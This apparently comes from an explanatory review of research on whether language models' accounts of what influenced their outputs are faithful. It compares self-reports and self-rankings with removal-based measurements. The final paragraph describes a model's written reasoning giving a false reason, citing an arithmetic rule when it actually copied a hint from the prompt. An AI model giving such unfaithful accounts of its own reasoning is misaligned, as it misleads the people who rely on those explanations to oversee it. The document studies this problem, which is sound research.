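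In a more informative comparison, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and human annotators the same question about pivot words in maths problems that they had asked the models. The models' answers about themselves agreed with these outside judges' answers with a Cohen's κ between 0.55 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Jiang and colleagues take this as support for using a model as its own judge. But the outside judges could see only the text, not how the model had processed it. The similar answers suggest that the models, too, mostly judged whether a word looked relevant. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the models' answers were plausible but often not faithful.

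A better test of self-knowledge would include words that have no effect and ask another model to make the same predictions from the same text. If a model predicted changes in its own output better than the other model did, it would have some information about itself that the text doesn't contain. The existing results don't show this, but all four models often gave wrong answers about deletions, so a model's statement that a word had no influence can't replace deleting the word and measuring the change.

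### Rankings that models give themselves

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a different kind of account, in which a model ranks the parts of its context by importance. On summarisation and question-answering tasks, they compared these rankings with scores obtained by removing parts of the context and measuring the effect on the output. The scores were better at identifying the parts with the greatest effect, even when the rankings came from DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time.

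The comparison favors the removal-based methods, because they had already run the model on many altered contexts and the test then altered the context in a similar way. The models had to rank the parts without any such runs. The result is a good reason to measure effects when the extra runs are practical, but it doesn't show that the models' rankings are worthless. Showing that would require comparing them with random orders.

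The reasoning that a model writes before its answer poses a further difficulty because it explains the answer and may also cause it. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that the influence of such reasoning on the answer and its faithfulness do not always go together. If deleting a sentence of the reasoning changes the answer, the model relied on that sentence, but the sentence may still give a false reason. For example, it may cite a rule of arithmetic when the model copied the answer from a hint in the prompt. Removing the hint and measuring the change in the answer's probability would test whether the model relied on the hint.
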